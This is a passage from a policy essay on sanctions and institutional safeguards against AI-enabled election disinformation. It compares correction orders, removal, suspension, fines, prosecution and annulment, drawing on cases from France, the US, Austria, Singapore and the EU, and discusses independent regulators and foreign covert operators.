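| Suspension of accounts or access to a model | Days | Strong evidence of common control or repeated breaches | Shutting down a whole campaign over a few messages |
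| Fine | Months or years | Clear and convincing evidence | Bankrupting small groups, while rich ones treat it as a cost |
| Criminal penalty | Years | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, including intent | Prosecuting opponents |
| Annulment of the election | Days or weeks after the vote | Serious, objective doubt about the result | Overruling the voters |

Corrections should usually come first because a mistaken one does the least damage. Urgent removal suits an impersonation or a false polling date, where a judge can check the facts within France's 48-hour limit. A removal order should lapse after five days unless a court confirms it after hearing both sides. In the United States, even a temporary order may be unlawful, because courts presume that orders stopping speech in advance are unconstitutional. Stewart and Littau note that some courts allow such orders after a final judgment of defamation,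 but that judgment would usually come too late for an election.

A suspension should cover only what is necessary. An operator has a weak case for keeping 5,000 fake accounts, but a campaign whose chatbot misreports one vote should have to remove only that statement and be allowed to keep the chatbot running.

Criminal penalties attract tactical complaints. Two weeks before a Massachusetts election, Brian Mannai asked for a criminal complaint against his opponent, Melissa Lucas, over her brochures, then told a press conference that they "could put her behind bars". In 2015 the state's highest court struck down the law he had used. Such laws may also do little against deepfakes. Stewart and Littau found no reported prosecution or lawsuit in the four years after Texas and California passed their 2019 deepfake laws. Prison should be possible only for deliberate lies that keep people from voting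 and for organised impersonation.

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts* would allow annulment only as a last resort. The irregularities must raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result, but the Commission thinks requiring proof that they changed it would be too strict. It also finds it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulment, so the hospital story would rarely be enough.

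Austria has used a looser test. Its Constitutional Court annulled the second round of the 2016 presidential election, partly because early results had spread before the polls closed and might have influenced voters. Grabenwarter (2026), in *The integrity of the democratic process and judicial control*, explains that the court asked only whether it could rule out an effect on the outcome. Under that test, almost any sizeable AI operation would put a close election at risk of annulment, and a losing side could run such an operation itself to create grounds for a new vote.

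### Keeping the government out of the decision

In 2023 a Singaporean minister ordered corrections to a TikTok video claiming that the government traces how people vote, according to The Online Citizen's *POFMA Office issues Correction Direction over TikTok post* (2023). The claim may well have been false, but a member of the government should not rule on claims about it.

Singapore's newer law on election deepfakes gives the power to the returning officer, who runs the election. The law has been in force since January 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads* (2025). A misrepresented candidate can request an order and declare that the content is fake. MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024) says that candidates who knowingly make a false declaration can be fined or lose the election result.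 These penalties would discourage tactical complaints and politicians who call genuine recordings fake.

An election officer may still owe their job to the governing party. The European Union requires some of its advertising regulators to have "full independence" from the industry and from political pressure, but a legal requirement alone does not make a regulator independent. Government and opposition parties should have to agree on the head of the authority, and the head's term should be longer than a parliament's. The authority should investigate breaches and a separate court should decide the cases, unlike in Brazil, where the court that decides cases also writes the rules.

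California's law lets any registered voter seek an order. Stewart and Littau expect laws to survive better if they let only candidates or an election commission bring cases. But the fake citizens in case C may not target anyone in particular, so the authority needs the power to start a case itself. The authority could protect the government by ignoring complaints, so complainants should be able to appeal if it refuses to act.

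Every order should state the exact message, the clause it broke and the evidence. The authority should publish its orders at once and, after the vote, a list of all complaints, including those it rejected. Suppose the government and the opposition run equally large campaigns, and 24 of 30 orders are against the opposition. If each order were equally likely to go against either side, a result at least this lopsided against the opposition would occur about once in 1,400 elections. That would justify having outsiders review the files, but it would not prove bias, because the opposition may have broken the rule more often.

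### Operators abroad

A foreign operator can ignore a fine. The European Union requires non-EU firms that sell political advertising services in the EU to appoint a representative in a member state, who can be held liable for the firm's breaches. A similar duty would work for a commercial chatbot vendor, but not for a covert group such as Storm-1516.

To act against covert groups, inspectors have to rely on people and companies they can reach, such as local paymasters, hosting firms and platforms. In July 2024 the US Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm that posed as invented Americans. The Regulatory Review reports that American prosecutors pursue such operations one case at a time, using emergency economic powers, money-laundering law and foreign-agent registration.

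Voters can't easily force a government to do more against foreign interference. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there was credible evidence of such interference in British democracy, but found no violation. Grabenwarter explains that the court left the UK wide discretion over its response, partly because the effect of disinformation on voters and election results is so uncertain.

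Governments may also be tempted to call domestic critics foreign agents. Repeating a foreign operation's claim does not make someone part of the operation, so the authority should have to show that a person knowingly took money or instructions from the operation before treating them as its agent.
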